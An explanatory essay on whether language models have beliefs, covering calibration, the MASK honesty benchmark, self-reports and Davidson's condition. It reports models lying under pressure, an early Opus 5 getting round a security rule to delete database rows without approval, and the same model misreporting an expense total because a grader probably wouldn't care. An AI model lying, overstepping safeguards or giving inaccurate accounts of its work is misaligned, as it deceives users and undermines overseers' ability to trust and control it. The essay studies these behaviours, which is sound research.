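Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients an 80 per cent chance of having kidney disease. If 80 of them have it, the model is well calibrated at that level of confidence. The 20 healthy patients don't count against its calibration, because about 20 in 100 such predictions should be wrong. If only 50 patients had the disease, the model would be overconfident, though no single patient's result would show this.

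A model can be well calibrated without distinguishing one case from another. About 18 per cent of the patients in Smolin and Wilder's kidney test had the disease, so a model that gave every patient a probability of 18 per cent would have been almost perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding whom to screen. The Brier score, which Hofweber and colleagues discuss, also reflects how close each credence is to the truth. It is the squared distance between the credence and 1 if the proposition is true, or 0 if it is false, so lower is better. A credence of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the proposition is true and 0.64 if it is false.

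The score also shows what is wrong with having a credence of 0.7 both that the man is ill and that he isn't. Whichever is true, the two credences together score 0.3² + 0.7² = 0.58. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would score 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, which is better either way. James Joyce proved in 1998 that for any credences that break the rules of probability, some coherent credences are closer to the truth whatever the facts are. But this gives a model a reason to be coherent only if its credences are supposed to be close to the truth. Hofweber and colleagues accept that this holds for models fine-tuned for truthfulness, but not for models that have only learned to predict text.

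Smolin and Wilder's results don't show whether a model's credences are accurate. If a model consistently estimated patients' risk at twice its real level, its bets could still be perfectly predictable. Good calibration wouldn't show that a model has credences, either. Keeling and Street quote a warning from Stephanie Lin and colleagues that a model could be calibrated by imitating a calibrated person.

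### Is prediction enough for belief?

Suppose the model has a credence of 0.15, accepts the 9-point bet and loses a point because the man is healthy. It hasn't made a mistake about him, because it allowed for both possibilities and accepting was the best choice given its credence. To be wrong about him, it would need an outright belief, which requires a credence above some threshold according to the Lockean thesis, or a tendency to take something for granted according to Ross and Schroeder. The model probably does take some things for granted here, such as that the man is 70. If the survey had recorded his age incorrectly, the model's assumption about his age would be a better candidate for a false belief, but the study didn't test for this.

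The results support describing the stronger models as having degrees of belief. Interpretationists would go further and say that if a credence of 0.15 explains the model's choices about the man well enough, the model has that credence. As Lederman and Mahowald (2024) point out in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, this view doesn't require the model to be conscious or intelligent. Smolin and Wilder don't commit themselves to the interpretationist view. They say a sceptic could accept all their findings and still deny that models have beliefs.

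An obvious objection is that this approach would give beliefs to far too many things. A hospital could write a short program that calculates each patient's risk from age, weight and blood pressure, and accepts a bet whenever the risk is above a threshold. One number would predict the program's choices perfectly, but most people wouldn't say it has any degree of belief about the patient. DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, argues that this approach attributes mental states to artificial systems too freely. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, has a similar worry about Chalmers's quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, could be said to quasi-desire to know more about its user, but the difference between ELIZA and a language model doesn't feel to Congdon like one of degree.

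Interpretationists can accept that very simple systems have beliefs, as Lederman and Mahowald note, or they can require more than success at one task. Wilder writes in a blog post that predictability isn't enough, and that the predictions have to come from treating the system as at least somewhat rational. The hospital's program is useless at Werewolf, whereas the same formula predicted a capable model's choices in three unrelated subjects. This difference is a good reply to the hospital example, but adding two more programs, one for Werewolf and one for surveys, wouldn't make it much more plausible that the combined system believes anything.

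Keeling and Street describe a disagreement about what human credences are. On a behaviourist view, a credence is a convenient way to summarise a person's choices, while on a mentalist view it is a mental state that helps to cause them. Smolin and Wilder have good evidence that the stronger models have credences in the behaviourist sense, at least for simple decisions like these. To show that the models have them in the mentalist sense, researchers would have to find something in a model's activations that varies with *z*, and show that changing it changes which bets the model accepts. The hospital's program would also pass that test, because its risk score causes its choices. A mentalist who wants to exclude the program must therefore require something more, such as that the state also responds to new evidence and affects reasoning about other things.

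Interpretationism does include a standard for belief, since Wilder cites Daniel Dennett's view that interpreters should expect a system to believe roughly what it ought to, given its information and purposes. But this is a standard of rationality, and a rational belief can be inaccurate. If the man has kidney disease despite his healthy profile, a model that has seen only the profile still ought to have a low credence that he is ill.

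## A model that denies what it otherwise answers: assessing reported beliefs

The US poverty rate in 2020 was 11.4 per cent. Suppose a language model gives this figure whenever someone simply asks for it. A developer then instructs the model to act as press officer for a politician who says she has almost ended poverty. A journalist asks whether the rate was above 5 per cent, and the model replies that it wasn't.

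The reply is false, and the journalist also objects that it conflicts with what the model answers when it has no reason to mislead anyone. The model doesn't seem to be mistaken about poverty, though, since its other answers are right. A full assessment therefore has to cover whether the reply is true, whether it matches the claim the model otherwise treats as true, and whether that claim is true.

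If the statement and the underlying claim answer the same yes-or-no question, any two of these assessments determine the third. For example, if a statement is true and matches the underlying claim, the claim must also be true. Only four of the eight combinations are then possible. All eight are possible when the statement is more or less precise than the claim. In this table, a statement matches if it follows from what the model treats as true, allowing for rounding.

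| The model says | It otherwise treats as true | Statement true? | Match? | Underlying claim true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11.4% | 11.4% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Above 5% | 15% | Yes | Yes | No |
| 11.4% (made up) | Above 5% | Yes | No | Yes |
| 11.4% | 4% | Yes | No | No |
| 11% | 11.4% | No | Yes | Yes |
| 15% | 15% | No | Yes | No |
| 4% | 11.4% | No | No | Yes |
| 4% | 15% | No | No | No |

Some of these cases are rare. A model that treats 4 per cent as true but says 11.4 per cent, the correct figure, to alarm people has tried to mislead them and told the truth by accident. A model that says 11 per cent instead of 11.4 is not strictly accurate, but nobody would object to the rounding. The cases that matter most in practice are the honest mistake, where the model says 15 per cent and treats it as true, and the press officer's denial, where it says something false while treating the correct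 answer as true.

### How MASK tests for lies

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, try to distinguish these two cases. They call a model honest if its statements match its beliefs, and accurate if its beliefs are true. They complain that developers often present tests of accuracy as tests of honesty. A model with more accurate beliefs will do better on such a test, even if it would lie just as readily.

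Their benchmark has 1,500 examples, 1,000 of them public. Each concerns a claim with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 per cent. The test works like this:

1. The researchers give the model a prompt, written by a person, that creates a reason to say something false.
2. Separately, they ask it a neutral question about the same claim three times.
3. If it's a yes-or-no claim, they also ask two related questions.
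4. Another language model works out which answer each reply gives, and a program compares them.

Scale Labs' *MASK*, a public ranking of models on the benchmark, includes a question about whether living woolly mammoths can be found in the San Diego Zoo. A model that says "no" three times should also say, for instance, that mammoths are extinct. If its answers don't agree, the researchers classify it as having no belief about the matter and don't count what it said under pressure as a lie. They labelled 150 examples by hand to check the automatic scoring, and the two methods agreed on 86.4 per cent of them.

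Ren and colleagues define lying as saying something that differs from what one believes, with the intention that someone will accept it. They chose situations in which the reply could plausibly deceive someone, such as a grant proposal or a press statement, rather than testing for this intention in each case. They left out obviously fictional prompts. They also left out prompts that offer "new evidence", because these might change what the model believes rather than tempt it to lie.

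Among the ten models whose rates Ren and colleagues list, Grok 2 lied most often, in 63 per cent of examples, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet least often, in 26.6 per cent. GPT-4o lied in 44.5 per cent. Across the 27 models they compared, those trained with more computation were generally more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but tended to be less honest (−0.60). This suggests that a model's honesty depends on more than how much it knows, though it doesn't show that training makes models lie. Ren and colleagues point to design decisions and fine-tuning as other factors.

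The honesty score is easy to misread because it's the percentage of examples in which the model didn't lie. Suppose a model lies in 30 of 100 examples, is honest in 40, and avoids the question or has no stable belief in the other 30. It scores 70, although it told the truth in only 40 examples. A model that gave a different neutral answer every time would score 100. Scale Labs warns about this, and puts the share of evasive replies and missing beliefs at roughly 25 to 35 per cent.

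Some later models have done much better. On Scale Labs' private examples, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 95.3 when it reasoned before answering, while GPT-4o scored 60.1. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of results that Anthropic published, Claude Mythos Preview scored 95.4 per cent and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.3 per cent. Claude Opus 5, which was released in July 2026, lied slightly more often than Mythos Preview and Claude Sonnet 5 but less often than the other models compared, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model.

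Anthropic used the public examples, so its scores aren't directly comparable with Scale Labs' ranking. Those examples have also been available since 2025, so later models may have learned from them. Even so, the change is large enough that the lying rates from 2025 are a poor guide to current models.

### Are five matching answers a belief?

Ren and colleagues acknowledge that philosophers dispute whether models believe anything. For their purposes, they define a model's belief as the answer it gives when nobody is pressing it to lie, provided that answer is consistent with its answers to related questions.

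Their test is good at excluding guesses. A model that answered each question by tossing a coin would pass only one time in 16, because the chance that its three direct answers agree is 1/4 and the chance that both related answers fit is also 1/4. The test is weaker for questions about figures, which have no related questions, since the model only has to repeat the same number.

The test can also miss beliefs. If a model has a 0.9 probability of saying "yes" each time, its three answers agree with probability 0.9³ + 0.1³ = 0.73. So in more than a quarter of tests, the researchers would conclude that it had no belief. Lowering the temperature would make the answers agree more often without changing what the model had learned.

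A more serious worry is that a program that looked up its answers in an encyclopedia would also pass Ren and colleagues' test. They describe a better one, writing that a model that believes Paris is the capital of France will also use that fact when someone in the south of France asks for directions to the capital. But their test only involves questions and answers, and doesn't check whether the model relies on a claim in tasks where nobody has mentioned it. Slocum and colleagues did check this, with the cake temperature.

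Some examples have no neutral questions. In 27 per cent of Scale Labs' private set, the model's instructions give it the facts in confidence and encourage it to tell the user something else. The testers assume that the model believes what it has read. This is reasonable if the model reads a memo reporting a product fault, since a press officer who read it would normally believe it too. But Slocum and colleagues found that models often abandoned false claims they had only read in their instructions. So a model can rely on a claim for a conversation without holding it firmly.

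The comparison still holds. If the model reliably says 11.4 per cent except when it has a reason to please a politician, something is wrong with what it tells the journalist, whether or not the state behind its other answers counts as a belief. Matching answers to neutral questions show what a model treats as true when it answers questions. To show that it has a belief, researchers would need to find that it also uses the claim in its plans and choices, or that its activations represent the claim.

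### The model, the conversation and the character

Calling the press officer's reply a lie raises a further problem, because the researchers ask their neutral questions in a separate conversation from the prompt that creates the pressure. This doesn't matter if the believer is the trained model, since the same weights produce both answers. But if Chalmers is right that a user talks to an entity tied to a single conversation, the researchers are comparing two different entities. The press officer says the rate was below 5 per cent, and the entity in the other conversation says it was 11.4 per cent. Their disagreement wouldn't show that the press officer was lying.

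The model is also playing a part. An actor who plays a corrupt politician says many false things on stage, but he isn't lying, because he doesn't expect the audience to believe him. Nobody has told the journalist that she is watching a performance, so the reply can deceive her even if the model is only playing a character. But it is a lie only if whoever is speaking to her also treats it as false.

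One experiment by Ren and colleagues provides some evidence that this can happen within a single conversation. After GPT-4o had answered under pressure, they asked it a follow-up question designed to take it out of its role, and checked whether it admitted to having lied. Its admissions and denials matched their own classification in 83.6 per cent of cases, excluding evasive replies. This is much better than always confessing, which would have matched at least 49 per cent of the time, since GPT-4o lied in 44.5 per cent of examples and no model in the comparison was clearly honest in more than 46 per cent.

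The follow-up question may still have brought in a different character, one who disagreed with the press officer. Ren and colleagues mention the opposite risk, that the model may stay in character and keep defending the lie. They also found that adding an instruction to be honest raised the honesty scores of two small Llama 2 models by about 12 and 9 points, with no change to the weights. So honesty, at least, seems to depend partly on the conversation.

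Different claims may belong to the trained model, to a conversation or to a character the model is playing. If the model gives the figure as 11.4 per cent when playing an off-duty press officer, a tutor and a travel guide, it makes sense to attribute the claim to the trained model. If a claim appears only after something a user has said, and later answers in that conversation depend on it, it belongs to the conversation. If the model stops making the claim as soon as someone asks it to stop acting, the claim was probably only part of the character.

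Anthropic describes an apparent false belief that seems limited to one conversation. In one task, an early version of Opus 5 tried to delete rows from a company's database, and a security rule blocked it. The model considered handing the job back to the user, but went ahead with a workaround. Researchers used a tool that translates a model's activations into short English descriptions. The descriptions from just before the workaround suggested that the model thought the user had approved the deletion, although the user had not.

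If the tool was right, this is a plausible example of a false belief that guided an action, partly because nobody asked the model to pretend that it had approval. But the description might also reflect a rationalisation, or text about approval that the model was considering and didn't accept. Like a probe, the tool could also be wrong about what the activations represent.

### Reports about oneself

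Suppose the journalist asks the model, "Do you believe the rate was above 5 per cent?" People usually answer such questions by thinking about the subject, here poverty, rather than examining their own minds. A model might do the same. Whatever leads it to say "The rate was above 5 per cent" could also lead it to say "I believe the rate was above 5 per cent". So if the model has beliefs, it could report many of them correctly without being able to observe them.

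This wouldn't help the model report how sure it is or why it gave an answer, because those reports are about the model rather than about poverty. Recent evidence on such reports is mixed. Anthropic found a surprising number of cases in which Opus 5 stated an answer confidently although it was unsure. Its tone then misrepresented how sure it was, whether or not the answer was true.

In another example, an early version of Opus 5 was checking expenses and noticed that two rules applied to the same receipt, so adding both charges would count it twice. It wrote in its reasoning that it would include both and mention the overlap, but the final report gave the doubled total without mentioning the overlap. According to the tool that translates activations, the model was also thinking that a grader probably wouldn't care, although nobody had told it there was a grader. If the tool is right, the model's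 written reasoning left out part of why it did this.

The tool also suggested that when the model invented facts, it often represented them as invented. That would make these statements more like lies than honest mistakes. Anthropic ran this analysis largely on conversations that its monitoring had flagged as concerning, so the results don't show how common such cases are.

In a related test, the UK AI Security Institute had models continue conversations in which they had already compromised safety research. It found a discrepancy between reasoning and output in 1.6 per cent of cases for Opus 5 and 15.6 per cent for Claude Mythos 5. Models from one developer can therefore differ greatly in how well their reasoning matches what they do.

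Opus 5 often tells interviewers that it can't introspect reliably. This is also a report about itself, so it needs checking too. The model may say this because it's true, or because similar statements did well in training. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, warns that what models say about their inner experiences depends heavily on the context of the discussion. Reports of belief should therefore be compared with other evidence, such as the choices a model makes.

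### What developers ask of a model

Developers have not always separated honesty from accuracy. Ren and colleagues point out that in 2023 Anthropic described its honesty evaluations as testing whether a model provides accurate and factual information. By that standard, a model that sincerely answers 15 per cent is less honest than one that answers 11.4 per cent to deceive someone.

The *System Card* for Opus 5 uses MASK to measure whether the model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure, and a separate test to measure whether its answers to factual questions are correct. On the factual test, Opus 5 was 11 per cent more accurate than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, but its rate of false answers was also 6 per cent higher. Accuracy and the rate of false answers can both rise if a model responds "I don't know" less often.

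Anthropic says it fine-tunes Claude towards the values in a document it calls Claude's constitution. A developer might want such a document to require a model to assert only what it believes. This rule would forbid the press officer's denial but allow a sincere answer of 15 per cent. A rule to assert only what is true would forbid both, but a model could follow it only by relying on what it takes to be true, so the two rules would lead to much the same answers. A model that broke only the second rule would be sincere but misinformed, and would need better information.

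A developer also can't give a model beliefs by telling it to say only what it believes. A model with no beliefs could follow that rule only by saying nothing. In practice, the developer would reward the model for giving the same answer with and without pressure. That consistency would be useful to the journalist, but a model could learn it whether or not it had beliefs.

### Davidson's condition

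In essays of the 1970s and 1980s, the American philosopher Donald Davidson argued that nobody can have a belief without understanding that beliefs can be mistaken. No test of consistency would reveal whether a model has that understanding.

One of Davidson's arguments is about surprise. Suppose someone believes there is a coin in her pocket, reaches in and finds nothing. According to Davidson, her surprise involves realising that her belief was false, not just replacing it with another. To realise this, she needs the idea of a belief as something that can be true or false independently of her. Davidson concluded that a creature without this idea can't be surprised in this way, and that a creature incapable of such surprise has no beliefs.

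Many philosophers think this requirement is too strict. A dog that looks surprised to find its bowl empty and starts searching elsewhere seems to have believed there was food in the bowl. It can replace its old picture of the bowl without thinking of that picture as a mistake. Children under about four often fail to predict that someone with a false belief will look for a toy in the wrong place, but few people conclude that three-year-olds have no beliefs about where their toys are.

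A defender of Davidson's condition could say that young children understand more than this task shows, or that dogs have simpler states that resemble beliefs. But those simpler states can also misrepresent the world and lead to failed actions. If the dog's state is wrong about the bowl, something can be incorrect without meeting the condition, which would settle only whether to call the state a belief.

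People meet the condition and dogs do not, so it is still worth asking whether language models do. Models can discuss mistaken beliefs in great detail, which suggests they could meet it, but they might only be repeating what people write about the subject.

### "I believe that. Do I believe that?"

Suppose a user tells a model, "I believe that the US poverty rate in 2020 was below 5 per cent", and then asks, "Do I believe that?" The correct answer is "yes", because she has just said that she believes it, even though she is wrong about the rate. A model that answers "no" has apparently confused what she believes with what is true.

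Mirac Suzgun, James Zou and their co-authors tested 24 models on about 13,000 questions about beliefs and facts, including questions like this. Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025) says their results reveal gaps in how models understand human perspectives. Nature Asia's press release *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) reports that models released from May 2024 onwards were on average 34.3 per cent less likely to acknowledge a user's false belief than a true one, compared with 38.6 per cent for older models. Instead of acknowledging the false belief, the models corrected the user.

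The newer models could tell true from false statements about 91 per cent of the time, so the problem wasn't mainly ignorance of the facts. They also did much better when the belief was someone else's. With sentences such as "Mary believes that…", the newer models' accuracy fell by only 1.6 per cent when the belief was false, compared with 15.5 per cent for the older ones. If the newer models couldn't separate belief from fact, they should have failed on these sentences too.

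Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase*, looked more closely at the wording. They gave ten models 1,000 statements, half of them false, using "I believe" and 17 alternative expressions. With "I believe", the models were 28 percentage points more accurate when the statement was true than when it was false. The gap grew to 50 points with "I vaguely remember", but with "I seriously doubt" the models were 14 points more accurate when the statement was false.

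A single tendency to check facts would explain both the usual gap and its reversal. If a user doubts something true and asks whether she doubts it, a model that is checking facts may answer "no" because her doubt is misplaced. If she doubts something false, the same model will find nothing to correct.

To test this explanation, Nguyen and Salim added instructions about fact-checking. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the statement was false.

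| User's expression | No added instruction | Must check facts | Must not check facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Believe", "think", "suppose", "am certain" (average) | 48.3 | 37.2 | 80.7 |
| "Vaguely remember" | 33.4 | 25.0 | 62.0 |
| "Am 80% confident" | 57.0 | 36.0 | 81.5 |
| "Seriously doubt" | 69.1 | 61.2 | 80.6 |

The models' written reasoning fits this pattern. When a statement was false, the models answered correctly 25.1 per cent of the time if they checked the statement in their reasoning, and 75.8 per cent of the time if their reasoning took another form. Nguyen and Salim conclude that the models had mostly confused one task with another, and could report the user's belief when told which task to do.

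They also reduced the models' attention to the statement itself while answering. This raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on false beliefs from 59 to 71 per cent and hardly changed its ability to classify the statements as true or false. In the other nine models the effect was smaller, mixed or absent. All ten had publicly available weights, and each question took a single turn, so results may differ for closed models and longer conversations.

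The models' confusion is also more understandable than it looks, because people rarely ask others to confirm a belief they have just stated. A friend who heard "I believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Do I believe that?" might well assume the speaker was asking whether Sydney is the capital.

### What the answers show about Davidson's condition

Failing Davidson's condition is a poor explanation for why models in the study by Suzgun and his co-authors seem unable to recognise that someone believes a falsehood. It fits poorly with the results for Mary and with the effect of a single instruction not to check facts, since a person who lacked the concept of a false belief wouldn't acquire it from that instruction.

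Correct answers don't show that a model has the concept either. In Nguyen and Salim's questions, the user says "I suppose that" something is so, then asks whether she supposes it. A short program could answer "yes" whenever the two sentences contain the same words. In a sample of the models' reasoning, 16.8 per cent of passages mainly repeated what the user had said.

MASK doesn't settle whether models understand that beliefs can be false. A model that lied would have to understand this, because lying normally involves trying to give someone a false belief. But Ren and colleagues built the intention to deceive into their scenarios and didn't look for it in the model. A critic who denies that models have the concept of a false belief can therefore also deny that the press officer's reply was a lie in the full sense.

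These tests also concern other people's beliefs or the model's own statements, whereas Davidson's condition requires believers to understand that their own beliefs may be wrong. Suppose a model gives the 2020 poverty rate as 15 per cent and calculates that 49.5 million people in a country of 330 million are poor. A user then shows it the official figure of 11.4 per cent. Switching to the new figure would not by itself show that the model understands it could be wrong, because even a simple database can replace one number with another.

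The evidence would be better if the model distinguished between having been wrong about 2020 and the rate having changed since then. It would also need to correct its estimate of 49.5 million to about 37.6 million without being asked, and leave alone any answer that didn't depend on the error. If it could do this in many different subjects, it would be using the difference between what it had taken to be true and what was true, not just talking about it. A program that recorded which answers depended on which could do some of the same things, so a follower of Davidson who still denied that the model understood error would have to say what else understanding requires.
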